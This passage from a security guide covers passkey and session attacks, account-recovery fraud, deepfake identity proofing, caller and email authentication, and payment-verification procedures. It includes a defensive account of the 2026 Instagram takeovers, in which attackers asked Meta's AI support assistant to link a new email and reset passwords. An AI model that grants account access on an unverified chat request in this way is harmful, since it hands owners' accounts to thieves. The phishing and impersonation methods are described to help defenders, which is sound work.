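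Sites can fix this by no longer accepting the weaker method, at least for important accounts. Google's result of zero was for people who used only security keys, and Cloudflare required a key for every application. These restrictions probably contributed to both companies' results. Account recovery needs the same care, since it is another way to log in without the passkey.

### Approving the wrong request at the genuine site

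A thief can also avoid using a copied page. *Making unphishable 2FA phishable*, by the security developer Matthew Garrett (mjg59, 2022), describes how to do this with a login method meant for televisions and other devices on which typing is awkward. Normally the television displays a code, which its owner enters on a login page on their phone or computer. After the owner logs in, the service sends the television an access token.

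In device-code phishing, the thief's software pretends to be the television:

1. It asks the genuine login service for a code.
2. The thief sends the bookkeeper a link to the genuine login page with the code already filled in.
3. She logs in with her passkey, which works because she really is on the right site.
4. She presses "Allow", and the service sends the access token to the thief's software.

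The code expires quickly, but the thief can get around this by linking to a page that requests a new code when the victim clicks and then forwards her to the genuine site.

Every WebAuthn check succeeds here. The signature proves that the bookkeeper logged in at the genuine site, but not that she understood what she was approving. The screen may not help her much. In Garrett's example, the cloud service AWS displayed only "An application or device requested authorization using your AWS sign-in".

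Consent phishing exploits the same weakness. The thief registers an app with the login service and sends the bookkeeper to a genuine page that asks whether the app may read her mail. If she agrees, the app can read it without her password or passkey.

Checking the address bar doesn't help against either attack because the address is correct. An unfamiliar device or app in the account's settings is a better sign of an attack, though Garrett found the AWS logs of little use. He recommends turning off device codes where possible, and otherwise severely limiting what the resulting tokens can do. Programs on the user's own computer don't need device codes because the browser can pass them the token directly. To guard against consent phishing, a company can let employees connect only apps that an administrator has approved.

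### Stealing the session

After a passkey login, a site relies on a session cookie to recognize the user instead of asking for a new signature with every action. The cookie is usually a bearer token, so anyone with a copy can use it. Malware on the user's computer can copy the cookie from the browser's files, and the passkey can't prevent this because the login is already complete.

Attackers can also hijack a session through cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets them run their own script in a site's pages. The security researcher Helme writes that the 2026 breach of Canvas, an online learning platform, began when attackers took over administrators' sessions this way.

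One defense is to tie the session, as well as the login, to the device. In a device-bound session, the browser creates another key pair at login and keeps the private key in the computer's security hardware. The cookie expires soon, and the browser must sign a new challenge with that key to renew it. A thief who copies the cookie to another computer can use it until it expires but can't renew it.

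Tying cookies to a key doesn't stop malware on the victim's computer, or a malicious script in the page, from using the live session directly. An earlier scheme, Token Binding, also tied cookies to a key in the browser. WebAuthn once had a field for it, but W3C no longer expects anyone to use it.

A stolen session may appear in the site's records as one session active in two places, with no second login to explain it.

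### Extensions and scripts inside the page

Password managers that store passkeys often place their own code between the page and the browser's WebAuthn functions. In May 2026, Helme reported a problem with how 1Password's browser extension did this.

A site can instruct browsers to block WebAuthn on certain pages, such as those that load advertising or analytics scripts from other companies, in case somebody tampers with a script. Browsers obeyed the instruction, but the extension intercepted WebAuthn requests first and didn't check whether the site had blocked them. A malicious script could therefore start a real passkey login on a blocked page. If the user approved, the script could pass the signature to the site and log in as them.

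1Password closed the report without treating it as a vulnerability, arguing that the attacker must already be running code in the site's page. Helme accepts this argument for attacks that such code could carry out anyway, but not for this one, because the site had removed an ability and the extension restored it. Helme's objection seems right, particularly on a page where the user hasn't logged in and there is no session to steal.

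Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor include that it can't be bypassed or tampered with. The browser's check was sound, but the extension provided a way around it. Helme first proposed adding a check to the extension's code inside the page, then realized that a malicious script could tamper with it. The check belongs in a separate part of the extension that scripts in the page can't alter.

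Registration has a related weakness. A malicious script on the genuine site can let the user approve a new passkey, then replace the public key with the attacker's before it reaches the server. The origin is correct because the script runs on the genuine site. The user will probably find out when their passkey doesn't work at the next login, but by then the attacker may have logged in.

### A compromised device

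Berladskyy and Aßmuth ran two experiments in which an attacker controls software that WebAuthn depends on. In one, they altered the password manager KeePassXC so that it used a key pair they had chosen in advance. After the victim registered a passkey for a Google account as usual, the attackers could log in with their own copy of the private key. The altered program used the same key every time, which limited the victim to one passkey per site. This might have aroused suspicion, but a more careful attacker could avoid it.

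A site can guard against such a program by asking for attestation, a signed statement of which authenticator model created the key. The site could then accept only certain hardware keys, but many users would have to buy one.

In the other experiment, the attackers made the victim's browser accept their server as the genuine one. They added their own certificate authority to Firefox's trusted list, then redirected the victim's traffic on the local network. The browser showed and recorded the correct domain, so the victim's passkey signed a real challenge, which the attackers used to log in. The origin check is therefore only as reliable as the browser's method of verifying that a server owns its domain. An unfamiliar authority in the browser's list would be a warning sign.

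They also describe an earlier attack that needs no malware. It targets people who log in on a computer by scanning a QR code with their phone. The attacker has to lure the victim to a phishing page and be within Bluetooth range, which rules out most attacks from another country.

### Design lessons for other controls

The most general lesson is to have software compare the origin, because it can easily detect that supplier-mail.example isn't supplier.example, a difference people are bad at noticing. The firm's payment software can likewise compare the account number on the supplier's invoice with the one on file.

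It also helps if the user has no secret to hand over. A password manager may fill in passwords only on the correct site, but a worried user can still copy the password and paste it into the wrong one. If an employee approves payments by reading out a code, a caller who sounds like a colleague can ask for it. A signature that covers the exact amount and receiving account would be useless for any other payment. Those details matter because a signature that proves only who approved something can still authorize the wrong thing, as device-code phishing shows.

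Finally, the system has to refuse any weaker method. If a firm requires two people to approve a change of bank details except when a request is urgent, thieves will say their requests are urgent.

This last lesson is the hardest to follow, because genuine users also get stuck. In one Google experiment, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when the login check required it. Doerfler and colleagues found that the extra checks stopped 52% of legitimate users from signing in, although 97% got into their accounts within a short period. W3C recommends that sites encourage users to register more than one passkey, so that someone who loses a phone can still log in with another device.

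## Enrolling people and restoring lost access

A second passkey doesn't help someone who has lost both. Suppose a caller tells the supplier's IT help desk that she is the bookkeeper, that someone stole the bag with her phone and laptop, and that she must send invoices by noon. She sounds exactly like the bookkeeper and knows the employee number and date of birth the desk asks for. The desk deletes the old passkeys and gives her a temporary code to register a new one.

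If an impostor uses a voice clone to persuade a help desk to enroll a new passkey, that passkey will pass every check in WebAuthn. The origin is correct, and the signature verifies against the stored public key because the desk helped store the impostor's key. This attack is called help-desk impersonation, and it requires no phishing page or malware.

Every safeguard based on keys depends on enrolment, and replacing a lost key means enrolling its owner again. Whoever decides whether to accept the new key often relies on a face, a document or a story, all of which AI can forge.

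### The Instagram takeovers of 2026

In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through account recovery. Instagram's owner, Meta, had launched an AI support assistant that could reset passwords as well as answer questions (Meta, 2026), and had begun offering it to some people who couldn't log in.

Krebs on Security (2026) and Paganini (2026), in *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support*, describe the attack, largely from a video that hackers posted on the messaging service Telegram:

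1. The attacker used a VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the account owner's home. Meta's systems treated a familiar location as a good sign.
2. The attacker requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant.
3. The attacker asked the assistant to link a new email address to the account.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to the new address.
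5. The attacker typed the code into the chat and received an option to reset the password.
6. The attacker chose a new password and logged in.

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* quotes the video's short, polite request, which begins "Just link my new email address."

The one-time code proved only that the attacker could read the mailbox they had just named. Nobody who already controlled the account approved the new address. In the terms of Lampson and colleagues, A may appoint B to speak for A, but here the attacker (B) made the appointment without the account holder (A).

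Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path". The system should have compared the address the requester gave with the one on the account and refused if they differed. Instead, it sent a reset link to the stranger's address.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. According to the listing, the breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, about six weeks later. The attack may have begun earlier, since MacRumors (2026) cites a report that hackers had known of the method since March.

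The figure of 20,225 is an upper bound, because some of the users Meta counted may have been owners recovering their own accounts. Meta counted users who had no second login factor, whose passwords had been reset through the tool, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal Meta documents showing that about 34,000 accounts were affected, 20,000 of them were breached, and more than 3,500 usernames were changed. Short usernames sell for large sums, which explains much of the attackers' interest.

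Meta says that it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, and that it cancelled the outstanding reset links. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* cites reports of further takeovers after the company announced a fix. According to the article, Meta disputes that the best-known victim, the Obama White House's dormant account, was taken over by this method.

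### Accounts with a second factor

Reports conflict on whether a second factor, such as a code sent by text message, protected an account. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* says the attackers bypassed it entirely, and MacRumors says they apparently did so in some cases. Meta's letter says a new password let the attacker in only if the owner had not turned on a second factor. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who published the video said the same. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) was corrected on 10 June to say that attackers requested resets for accounts with a second factor but did not take them over.

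The second version seems more likely. The hackers had no obvious reason to understate what their method could do, and an owner who received a stream of reset messages might well have thought that the second factor had failed. Meta's count can't be used to check which version is right, because by definition it excludes accounts with a second factor. A second factor may have protected some of the roughly 14,000 accounts that Meta's documents list as affected but not breached, though Isaac and Tan don't say so.

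If the second factor did protect accounts, it was probably because the login page still required it after the assistant had changed the password. Accounts would lose this protection if the support desk could also turn off the second factor.

### A better assistant or a fixed check

One response to the attacks is to build an assistant that is harder to fool. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* observes that a human support worker might have suspected something was wrong when a stranger redirected a celebrity's recovery email. Perhaps a more capable model would too.

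But a human worker would have had much less evidence to judge by with an ordinary user's account. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher whom Krebs on Security interviewed, points out that callers also trick human support staff into giving away accounts. Even a cleverer assistant could not use the chat alone to tell an owner who has lost her old mailbox from a thief who wants her account, because both can send exactly the same words.

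The article recommends a fixed check outside the model. The function that changes the recovery address should proceed only if the user identified by the login session owns the account. The attacker controls the chat but not the session, so nothing typed in the chat can satisfy the check.

This works well for a user who is already logged in, but a locked-out user has no session. Recovery therefore needs a different fixed rule, such as sending the reset link only to an address that was on the account before the conversation began. Meta says this check failed. The rule helps owners who have forgotten their password, but it shuts out those who have also lost access to their mailbox.

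Strict rules therefore lock out some genuine users, which Meta had reason to avoid. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts rose by more than 30% in relative terms in the US and Canada that year. Users whose accounts the attackers stole told 404 Media they had no way to reach a human.

A company can keep most of this benefit by letting the assistant explain the options, collect information and start a recovery request, while ordinary code decides whether the request meets the conditions. Willison (2026) similarly argues that a support bot should not be able to complete an account takeover in one step. Meta said it would repair the address check before relaunching the tool. According to Isaac and Tan, Meta also paused an experimental chat for forgotten Instagram passwords but left its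 other AI support products running.

### The arithmetic of the weakest path

Suppose that an attack on the login page succeeds 0.01% of the time and that the recovery desk grants 2% of false claims. Ten thousand attempts at each would yield one account through the login page and 200 through the desk, so attackers, who can choose either route, will target the desk.

If an attacker tries each path once, and the two results are independent, the chance of getting in is:

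1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.02) = 2.01%

Making the login ten times stronger lowers this to 2.001%, a negligible change. Halving the desk's error rate lowers it to 1.01%. A company that has just bought security keys for everyone should probably spend next on improving the desk.

Attackers can also try again. If each false claim independently has a 2% chance of succeeding, 35 claims give a better than even chance that at least one succeeds. Limiting recovery attempts per account helps, but a thief who doesn't care whose account he gets can move on to another.

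Security also depends on how much each attempt costs the thief. The average cost of a stolen account is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If a call to a human desk costs the thief 10 euros in time and effort, a 2% success rate makes each account cost 500 euros. If an automated desk with the same error rate cuts the cost of an attempt to 5 cents, each account costs 2.50 euros. Meta advertised that its assistant typically responds in under five seconds, which helps thieves as well as owners. Replacing people with an assistant that has the same error rate can therefore still make accounts much less safe. AI callers could have the same effect on a desk with human staff by making calls cheaper.

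### Proving identity over a video link

For a stronger check, a help desk may ask the caller to show an identity document and then their face. This is identity proofing, which links a person to an official identity. The Decoder repeats a claim that some of the Instagram attackers faced a check of this kind, a video selfie, and beat it by giving the victim's public photos to an AI video generator.

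NIST's July 2025 guidelines on identity proofing say all types of remote proofing are "in some way vulnerable" to forged media. In an injection attack, the attacker's software inserts a fake video between the camera and the program that examines the footage. Matching the face to the photo on the identity document doesn't prevent this, because the fake video shows the right face.

NIST requires the service to look for signs that the video comes from software instead of a real camera, analyze the images for traces of forgery, and use a protected connection. In a live interview, staff must also make random requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object between the camera and their face. NIST warns that these protections won't stop every attack. Checking that a real camera produced the video depends less on how realistic a fake looks, but the applicant owns the device and may have tampered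 with it.

NIST allows software that inspects photographed documents to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and to reject up to 10% of genuine ones, so the document check is only a modest obstacle by itself. Passing it isn't enough to get an account, because the service must also check the details against reliable records and link the applicant to the document.

Questions about personal history are worse, and NIST forbids using them to verify identity. Knowing the bookkeeper's date of birth would not have helped the impostor at a help desk that followed this rule.

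A better kind of document carries data that its issuer has signed, as the chips in modern passports do. Software can check the signature, and an image generator cannot forge it. A valid signature proves that the data is genuine but not that the person presenting it is the rightful holder, so the service still needs a way to link that person to the document.

### Comparing ways to restore access

Each method of recovery trusts something different, and in most cases a perfect fake voice or face is not enough to defeat it.

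| Method | What it trusts | How it can fail | Cost to the genuine owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second enrolled key | The owner still has the spare | The owner loses both keys, or a thief steals the spare | Buying a spare and keeping it somewhere else |
| Proofing in person | A physical document and the staff who inspect it | A forged document, a lookalike or a bribed employee | A journey, and a legal identity already linked to the account |
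| A waiting period with notice to the old contact | The notice reaches the owner in time | The thief reads the old mailbox, or the owner is away | Days without access |
| Several approvers | The approvers check separately | One false story convinces them all | Delay, and more chances of refusal |
| A government identity wallet | The state's enrolment and the security of the phone | The state enrols the wrong person, or a thief can unlock the phone | Having a wallet and linking it beforehand |

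The second key is the best of these where it is available, because the owner can log in with the spare and nobody has to judge anything. A company can give each employee two keys on the first day, when it is already checking their identity.

A waiting period gives the real owner a chance to object. If 90% of owners would see the notice and object in time, a desk that wrongly grants 2% of false claims would let only 0.2% succeed. But a thief who is already in the mailbox can delete the notice, so the service should send it to every contact detail that was on file before the request, including a phone number. The thief could also object to the real owner's request, so an objection should lead to a stricter check, such as verifying identity in person, and not simply cancel the recovery.

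Requiring several approvers helps only if they are independent. Two independent approvers who each accept 2% of false claims would together accept 0.04%, or one in 2,500. If the second simply trusts the first, the figure is still 2%. It is safer to give them different things to check. For example, a manager could speak to the employee face to face while the help desk looks at the device records. Adding an approver also means more genuine users are refused. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of genuine requests, about 10% of genuine users will meet at least one refusal.

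Enrolling people and restoring lost access is much harder for some organizations than for others. The bookkeeper can walk to the IT desk with a colleague who has known her for ten years. Instagram can't ask hundreds of millions of people to visit an office, and many of its accounts have no legal name attached.

Some people can't meet the usual requirements, and NIST's examples include people who are homeless, victims of identity theft and people displaced by a natural disaster. It recommends trained "trusted referees", who can make exceptions, and "applicant references", who vouch for someone they know. The service must check a reference's identity at least as strictly as it would check the applicant's. These exceptions again depend on human judgement, and an attacker will try to qualify for them, so NIST requires a record of why each referee was needed and what they decided.

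At the firm that buys from the supplier, the accounts department is in effect a recovery desk too. It keeps a phone number and email address for each supplier and uses them to confirm unusual requests. Anyone who can change the phone number can later "confirm" a new bank account, and a thief might request the harmless-looking contact change a month before the bank change. A request to update a supplier's contact details therefore needs as much care as a request to update its bank details, including a notice to the old contacts.

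### Government identity wallets

An identity wallet is a phone app that holds signed credentials. EU law requires every member state to offer its residents at least one free wallet. Porcelli (2026) explains in *Clear Human Web* that the wallet holds a set of "person identification data" that the state signs and that must be unique to the person within that state.

A locked-out user could present this data to the site. The wallet would return the signed credential with proof that the phone holds the matching key, and the site would compare the identity with the one it recorded at enrolment. A deepfake would not help an attacker, because software makes the whole comparison.

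A site can use an identity wallet to restore access only if it recorded the person's identity beforehand. The wallet can prove that someone is Maria Rossi, but not that a nameless account belongs to her. Organizations that want to query a wallet must also register, under rules that apply from 24 December 2026. Porcelli notes that when a person presents the same credential to different sites, those sites can link their records of that person.

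The wallet doesn't remove the enrolment problem either. If its owner loses the phone, the state has to decide who is asking for a new credential. The advantage is that one public authority, which already keeps a population register, makes this decision instead of thousands of help desks.

### Personhood credentials

Some sites don't need to know who a user is and only want to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one attacker opens, say, 10,000 accounts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes a credential that shows a user is a person without giving a name. The paper sets three requirements. The issuer aims to give each person only one credential. The credential expires or requires regular renewal, to limit theft and transfer. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service, so that services and issuers can't trace the holder even if they pool their records.

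Porcelli's design achieves something similar with single-use tokens. A person's wallet proves to an issuer that it holds state identification data, and the issuer signs a limited number of tokens without seeing them. The browser later uses one token at each site that requests one.

A short calculation shows how a blind signature lets an issuer sign a message without seeing it. In the RSA version, leaving out some necessary padding, the issuer has a public key (N, e) and a private key d. All arithmetic is modulo N.

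1. The wallet chooses a token m and a random number r, and sends m × rᵉ to the issuer.
2. The issuer raises this to the power d and returns mᵈ × r, since raising rᵉ to the power d gives back r.
3. The wallet divides by r, which leaves mᵈ, a valid signature on m.

The issuer saw only m × rᵉ, which looks random, so it can't recognize the token when somebody uses it. A site can still verify the signature with the public key.

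The privacy of such a system depends on more than its cryptography. Adler and colleagues warn that a government issuing credentials may be able to force services to hand over records, so those records must not reveal who did what. Porcelli concedes that a site still receives the visitor's network address unless the visitor hides it with a tool such as Tor.

Exclusion is a harder problem. Porcelli's design defines a person as someone who holds state identification data, so anyone without it can't enter a participating site. World, a private project, scans irises instead and says it has verified about 18 million people. Its users don't need a state document, but some people will refuse the scan.

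Weaker tests of humanity have a different flaw. If people can take a test whenever they like, one determined person can take it twice under two names, as Ford (2020) points out in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*. Ford favours "pseudonym parties", where everyone enrols at the same time, because nobody can be in two places at once. This objection applies less to systems that check each newcomer against a register or a collection of iris scans.

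None of these methods stops people from selling or renting out their credentials. Porcelli cites Idena, which tested people at synchronized times but whose users still rented out their keys. A limit can, however, raise the price of an attack. If each person may appear as at most k visitors on a site during one validity period, an attacker who wants 10,000 fake visitors needs 10,000/k sellers, or 2,000 if k is 5, and must pay them again when the tokens expire. For comparison, in 2010 attackers could pay people as little as a dollar to solve a thousand of the puzzles that sites use to keep out bots. Porcelli's limit will hold only once wallets restrict each person to one pseudonym at the issuer.

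A personhood credential also doesn't show that its holder is honest or wrote the message it accompanies. Porcelli's scheme is designed to let people vouch, within their quota, for programs that act for them. The thief who wrote to the firm about the supplier's bank account could have attached a valid credential.

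## Confirming who is behind a call, a message or a payment order

Even if a credential proved that a human sent the email about the supplier's bank account, the firm would still need to know whether that person works for the supplier. Email, phone and messaging services offer some technical evidence of where a message came from, but it never proves that a particular person, such as the supplier's bookkeeper, sent it. The firm needs office procedures to confirm that.

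This kind of fraud, which US police call business email compromise, is common. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints from the public, lists 24,768 cases in 2025 with losses of $3.05 billion, an average of about $123,000 per case. Losses rose 10% from the year before.

Only 135 of those complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $30 million. The real figures are probably higher, because victims often can't tell whether an AI wrote an email or cloned a voice. But even if victims overlooked nine cases in ten, AI would account for only about a tenth of the losses. Most of the procedures below would be worth having even without voice cloning.

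### What email checks prove

Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, describe how a mail server can sign messages on behalf of a domain such as supplier.example:

1. The supplier's server signs the message and adds the signature and the name of the signing domain to the header.
2. The firm's server looks up the supplier's public key in the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names.
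3. It uses the key to check that nobody has changed the signed parts of the message.

With this signature, the domain's owner claims "some responsibility" for the message. But the signing domain doesn't have to match the address the reader sees. A thief could sign with his own domain and still put supplier.example in the "From" line.

A second standard, DMARC, deals with this. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) specifies that a message passes only if the domain in the "From" line matches one verified by DKIM or by SPF, an older check on which servers may send a domain's mail. The domain's owner can also ask other mail systems to quarantine or reject messages that fail, but those systems don't have to comply. Some genuine messages also fail, for example after a mailing list has altered them.

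A DMARC pass shows only that the domain's owner authorized the use of the domain. A thief who registers supplier-mail.example can set up DKIM and DMARC there, and his messages will pass. He can also send from any mailbox with "Supplier Accounts" as the display name, which DMARC doesn't check. The firm's software can catch both tricks by comparing the sender's domain with the one in the supplier's record. Neither check can catch a thief using the bookkeeper's real mailbox, because both verify only the domain and not who sent the message.

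### What caller ID proves

Internet calling systems let callers display a number that isn't theirs. The main American defence is STIR/SHAKEN, which the US telecoms regulator, the FCC (2023), describes as verifying that the caller ID matches the caller's number. The phone company where the call starts signs a statement about it, and the company that delivers the call checks the signature. The statement has one of three levels, which 46 Labs' *Attestation Levels of Stir/Shaken calls* defines as follows:

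| Level | What the signing company has established | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Who its customer is, and that the customer may use the number | A subscriber on the company's own system |
| B (partial) | Where the call originated, but not the right to use the number | A phone behind an office switchboard |
| C (gateway) | Only where it received the call from | A call that arrives through an international gateway |

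Even an A-level attestation doesn't show who is speaking or whether they are honest. A thief who rents a phone number may get an A for it, then pose as a supplier and claim that its phone number has changed. According to Bird's *What is STIR/SHAKEN, and what are attestation levels A, B and C?*, the FCC lets each company decide how to check a caller's right to a number, so some A's rest on better checks than others.

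If the thief fakes the supplier's own number from abroad, the call should get a C. Many honest foreign calls also get a C, so the firm can't refuse every call with that grade. The system also depends on phone companies adopting it, and older equipment along the route can drop the signature. It is used mainly in North America, so a firm that pays its suppliers in euros may not benefit from it.

### Asking the caller's own phone or bank

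*How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) describes one of two checks Google introduced in 2026, which covers calls between people who know each other. When a contact calls, their phone also sends a silent encrypted confirmation. If that doesn't arrive, the receiving phone queries the contact's phone to see whether it is making a call. If it isn't, the receiving phone warns the user to hang up.

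Both people must use Google's phone app, and the check presumably can't produce a warning if the contact's phone is switched off.

The other check is for banks. Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) explains that when a call appears to come from a participating bank, the phone checks with the bank's app whether the bank is really calling. If the app confirms that it isn't, the phone ends the call. Banks can also list numbers they never use for outgoing calls.

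Google's descriptions differ on what happens when the app gives no clear answer. Google's help page *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* says the phone ends the call if the bank can't confirm it. Ending the call is safer, but a fault in the bank's system could then cut off genuine calls.

There isn't much evidence yet of how well these checks work. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*, quotes Banco do Brasil reporting "meaningful results", without figures. Google has also tested a warning that makes people wait 30 seconds before continuing if they open a financial app while sharing their screen with an unknown caller. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* credits the UK pilot with helping thousands of users end such calls, but that number means little without knowing how many saw the warning and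 carried on.

The two caller checks also work only when a thief imitates a number the phone recognizes. A stranger who calls from an unfamiliar number and claims to be from the bank triggers neither check.

### What a messaging key proves

In an encrypted messenger, each account or device has its own key pair. The sender's app usually gets the recipient's public key from the company that runs the service, so a dishonest company, or someone who hacked its server, could supply an attacker's key instead.

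Two people can rule this out by comparing keys when they meet. They scan a QR code on each other's phones or check that both screens show the same number. Google offers this in its Key Verifier feature. If a thief later gets a friend's phone number moved to his own device, which is called a SIM swap, the friend's contact entry will show that the key is no longer verified. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, with losses of $17 million.

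Comparing codes fails if the two people send them through the chat they are trying to check, since an attacker in the middle could replace them. It also does little good if people ignore later warnings that a key has changed, which is tempting because a key normally changes when someone buys a new phone.

Key transparency lets people check each other's keys without meeting. The messaging company publishes all its users' keys in a log that it can add to but can't secretly rewrite. Each user's app checks that the log shows the right key for its own account, and outside auditors check that everyone sees the same log. This makes it hard for the company to give one person a false key without being noticed. But if an impostor opened the account, the log will correctly list the impostor's key.

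A matching key therefore ties a message to an account or device. It doesn't show who is holding the phone.

### Calling back on a known number

None of these checks identifies the person on the line. Calling back doesn't quite do so either, but it lets the recipient choose the channel, which makes an impostor's job much harder:

1. End the call, or leave the message unanswered.
2. Find a phone number in a record that existed before the request, such as a signed contract or the back of a bank card.
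3. Dial that number and ask for the person who supposedly made the request.
4. Ask them to say what they requested, without telling them first.

The most common mistake is to call the number in the suspicious message, which reaches the thief again. Letting the caller "transfer" the call to a supervisor has the same effect.

A thief may also divert calls to the right number by persuading its owner to dial a code that turns on call forwarding. Pogorelec reports that, starting in early December 2026, some Android phones will warn users before such a code takes effect and stop apps from turning on forwarding in the background. The person calling back can't tell whether the other phone has this protection, so for large sums it is worth calling a second known number too.

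### Agreed phrases

Calling back is harder when the caller has an excuse for using an unfamiliar phone. A parent may hear a daughter's voice saying that she has been in an accident and is using a nurse's phone. People accept most cloned voices as real, so the parent can't rely on the sound of her voice. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to such "distress" scams in 2025, according to the FBI.

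A family can prepare by agreeing on a phrase:

1. Choose it in person, and avoid anything that appears online, such as a pet's name.
2. Don't put it in emails or chats.
3. When a call seems strange, ask for the phrase without giving any hints.
4. If the caller can't produce it, hang up and try to reach the person another way.
5. Choose a new phrase after using the old one.

A frightened parent can easily defeat an agreed phrase by giving the caller part of it, or by accepting that the daughter is too upset to remember it. A thief can also get the phrase by calling the daughter first and imitating her mother's voice, since the phrase, like a six-digit login code, works for anyone who has heard it.

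The phrase is even less secure in an office, where many people know it, including some who have left. It may be enough for deciding whether to continue a conversation, but it shouldn't be enough to release a payment.

### The Arup video call

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering company Arup received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer (CFO) in the UK. The message was about a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee had doubts but put them aside. He joined a video call with what looked like the CFO and several colleagues.

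Everyone else on the call was fake. Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that the fraudsters had used public video and audio from YouTube. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator, adds that the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance. They played the instructions, found an excuse to end the meeting, and continued by instant message.

Over a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million ($25.6 million). He discovered the fraud when he contacted headquarters, about a week after the call according to Business Insider. Arup said the fraud hadn't compromised any of its internal systems.

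Calling headquarters on a number from the company directory before the first transfer would very probably have stopped it. But a request for secrecy gives an employee a reason not to call. The rule should therefore require a call for every new receiving account, even when no one is suspicious, and no director should be able to waive it.

In its answer, the Hong Kong government also passes on police advice for testing a video caller, such as asking them to turn their head or checking what they know. Either test would probably have exposed a recording, but both are a poor defence against a fake that can respond. The police also recommend verifying requests for money with a phone call, which should stay effective for longer. In May 2024, a fake CFO on a video call lasting nearly half an hour persuaded an employee of a different company to transfer almost HK$4 million.

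### Two people to release a payment

A firm can also make sure that deceiving one employee isn't enough:

1. One employee enters the payment, and the software doesn't allow them to release it.
2. Another employee logs in separately and sees the amount and the receiving account.
3. That employee checks them against the order and the supplier's record, or makes their own call.
4. The bank sends the money only after both have approved.

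Requiring two approvals fails if someone going on holiday lends a colleague their login. As with account recovery, the two approvals must be independent. If a second approver at Arup had joined the video call, the fraudsters might have convinced two people instead of one.

### When the genuine sender uses AI

The supplier's real bookkeeper may type three lines of notes and have an AI system turn them into a polite email. Her company's server signs the email as usual, and the signature is as valid as if she had chosen every word. Crocker and colleagues deliberately separate the signer's identity from the author's, and they allow a domain to have another company sign for it. The firm therefore learns which organization takes responsibility for the message, but not who or what wrote it.

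For most purposes, knowing who sent a message is more useful than knowing whether AI produced it. The same applies to calls. A caller who has lost her voice may speak through a computer, and a voice detector might flag her, but calling her back on her usual number would still reach her.

The signature doesn't show that she read the email before it went out. If the AI system copied an old account number into it by mistake, every check on the channel would still pass. When bank details change, the firm should ask her to read the number from the supplier's own bank records, not from the email.

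An AI assistant may also answer the supplier's phone. The firm then needs to know whether the supplier has authorized the assistant to confirm bank details. A signed mandate could show this. Without one, the clerk should ask to speak to a person on the supplier's list of authorized contacts.

### Confirming the supplier's new account

The clerk who receives the request for a new bank account could follow these steps. The times are rough guesses for a small office.

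| Step | Clerk's or colleague's time | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Put the change on hold and leave the old account in place | 1 minute | Entering the new account "for now" |
| Find a phone number on file, and check when it last changed | 3 minutes | Using a number that arrived with the request or shortly before it |
| Call the bookkeeper and ask her to read out the new account number | 5 minutes | Reading it to her and asking if it is right |
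| Have a colleague call a director at the supplier and approve the change | 8 minutes | Approving because the clerk sounds sure |
| Notify all the old contacts and wait one working day | 3 minutes | Skipping the wait because the invoice is urgent |

This takes about 20 minutes of work, spread over perhaps two or three days if people are slow to answer. If the firm handles 200 such changes a year and an hour of staff time costs 30 euros, the yearly cost is about 2,000 euros. Counting only staff time, the procedure pays for itself if it prevents one loss of 48,000 euros every 24 years. The main drawback of the delay is that it frustrates suppliers.

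Now suppose a thief controls the bookkeeper's mailbox. His email passes DKIM and DMARC, he knows the invoice number, and he can answer any question the clerk sends by email. The phone calls still work unless he can also get into the supplier's phones, which is possible if the supplier's internet phone system uses the same login as its email.

The thief could also deceive the bookkeeper herself, for example by sending her a message in the director's name announcing the new account. The clerk's call would then reach the right person, who would honestly read out the thief's account number. Calling the director as well should expose the fraud, provided the director checks and doesn't just assume the bookkeeper is right.

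For a large invoice, the clerk can also send one euro to the new account with a random reference, then call the bookkeeper and ask her to log in to the supplier's bank and read the reference back. If the account belongs to the thief, the payment won't appear on any statement she can open. This test, a form of challenge and response, adds perhaps another day. It doesn't help against a dishonest bookkeeper who opened the account herself, so here too the firm needs the director.

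If the money has already gone, the firm should call its bank immediately. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze stolen funds in 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. Most victims should expect worse odds, because the FBI learned of these cases early enough to try.

In one case, an elderly home buyer in Missouri received payment instructions from a compromised email account and sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent bank account. The FBI had the account frozen. A month later, a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognized the account from the earlier case and asked the sending bank to check the payment instructions. They turned out to be fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the money.

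## Checking where a photo, recording or text came from

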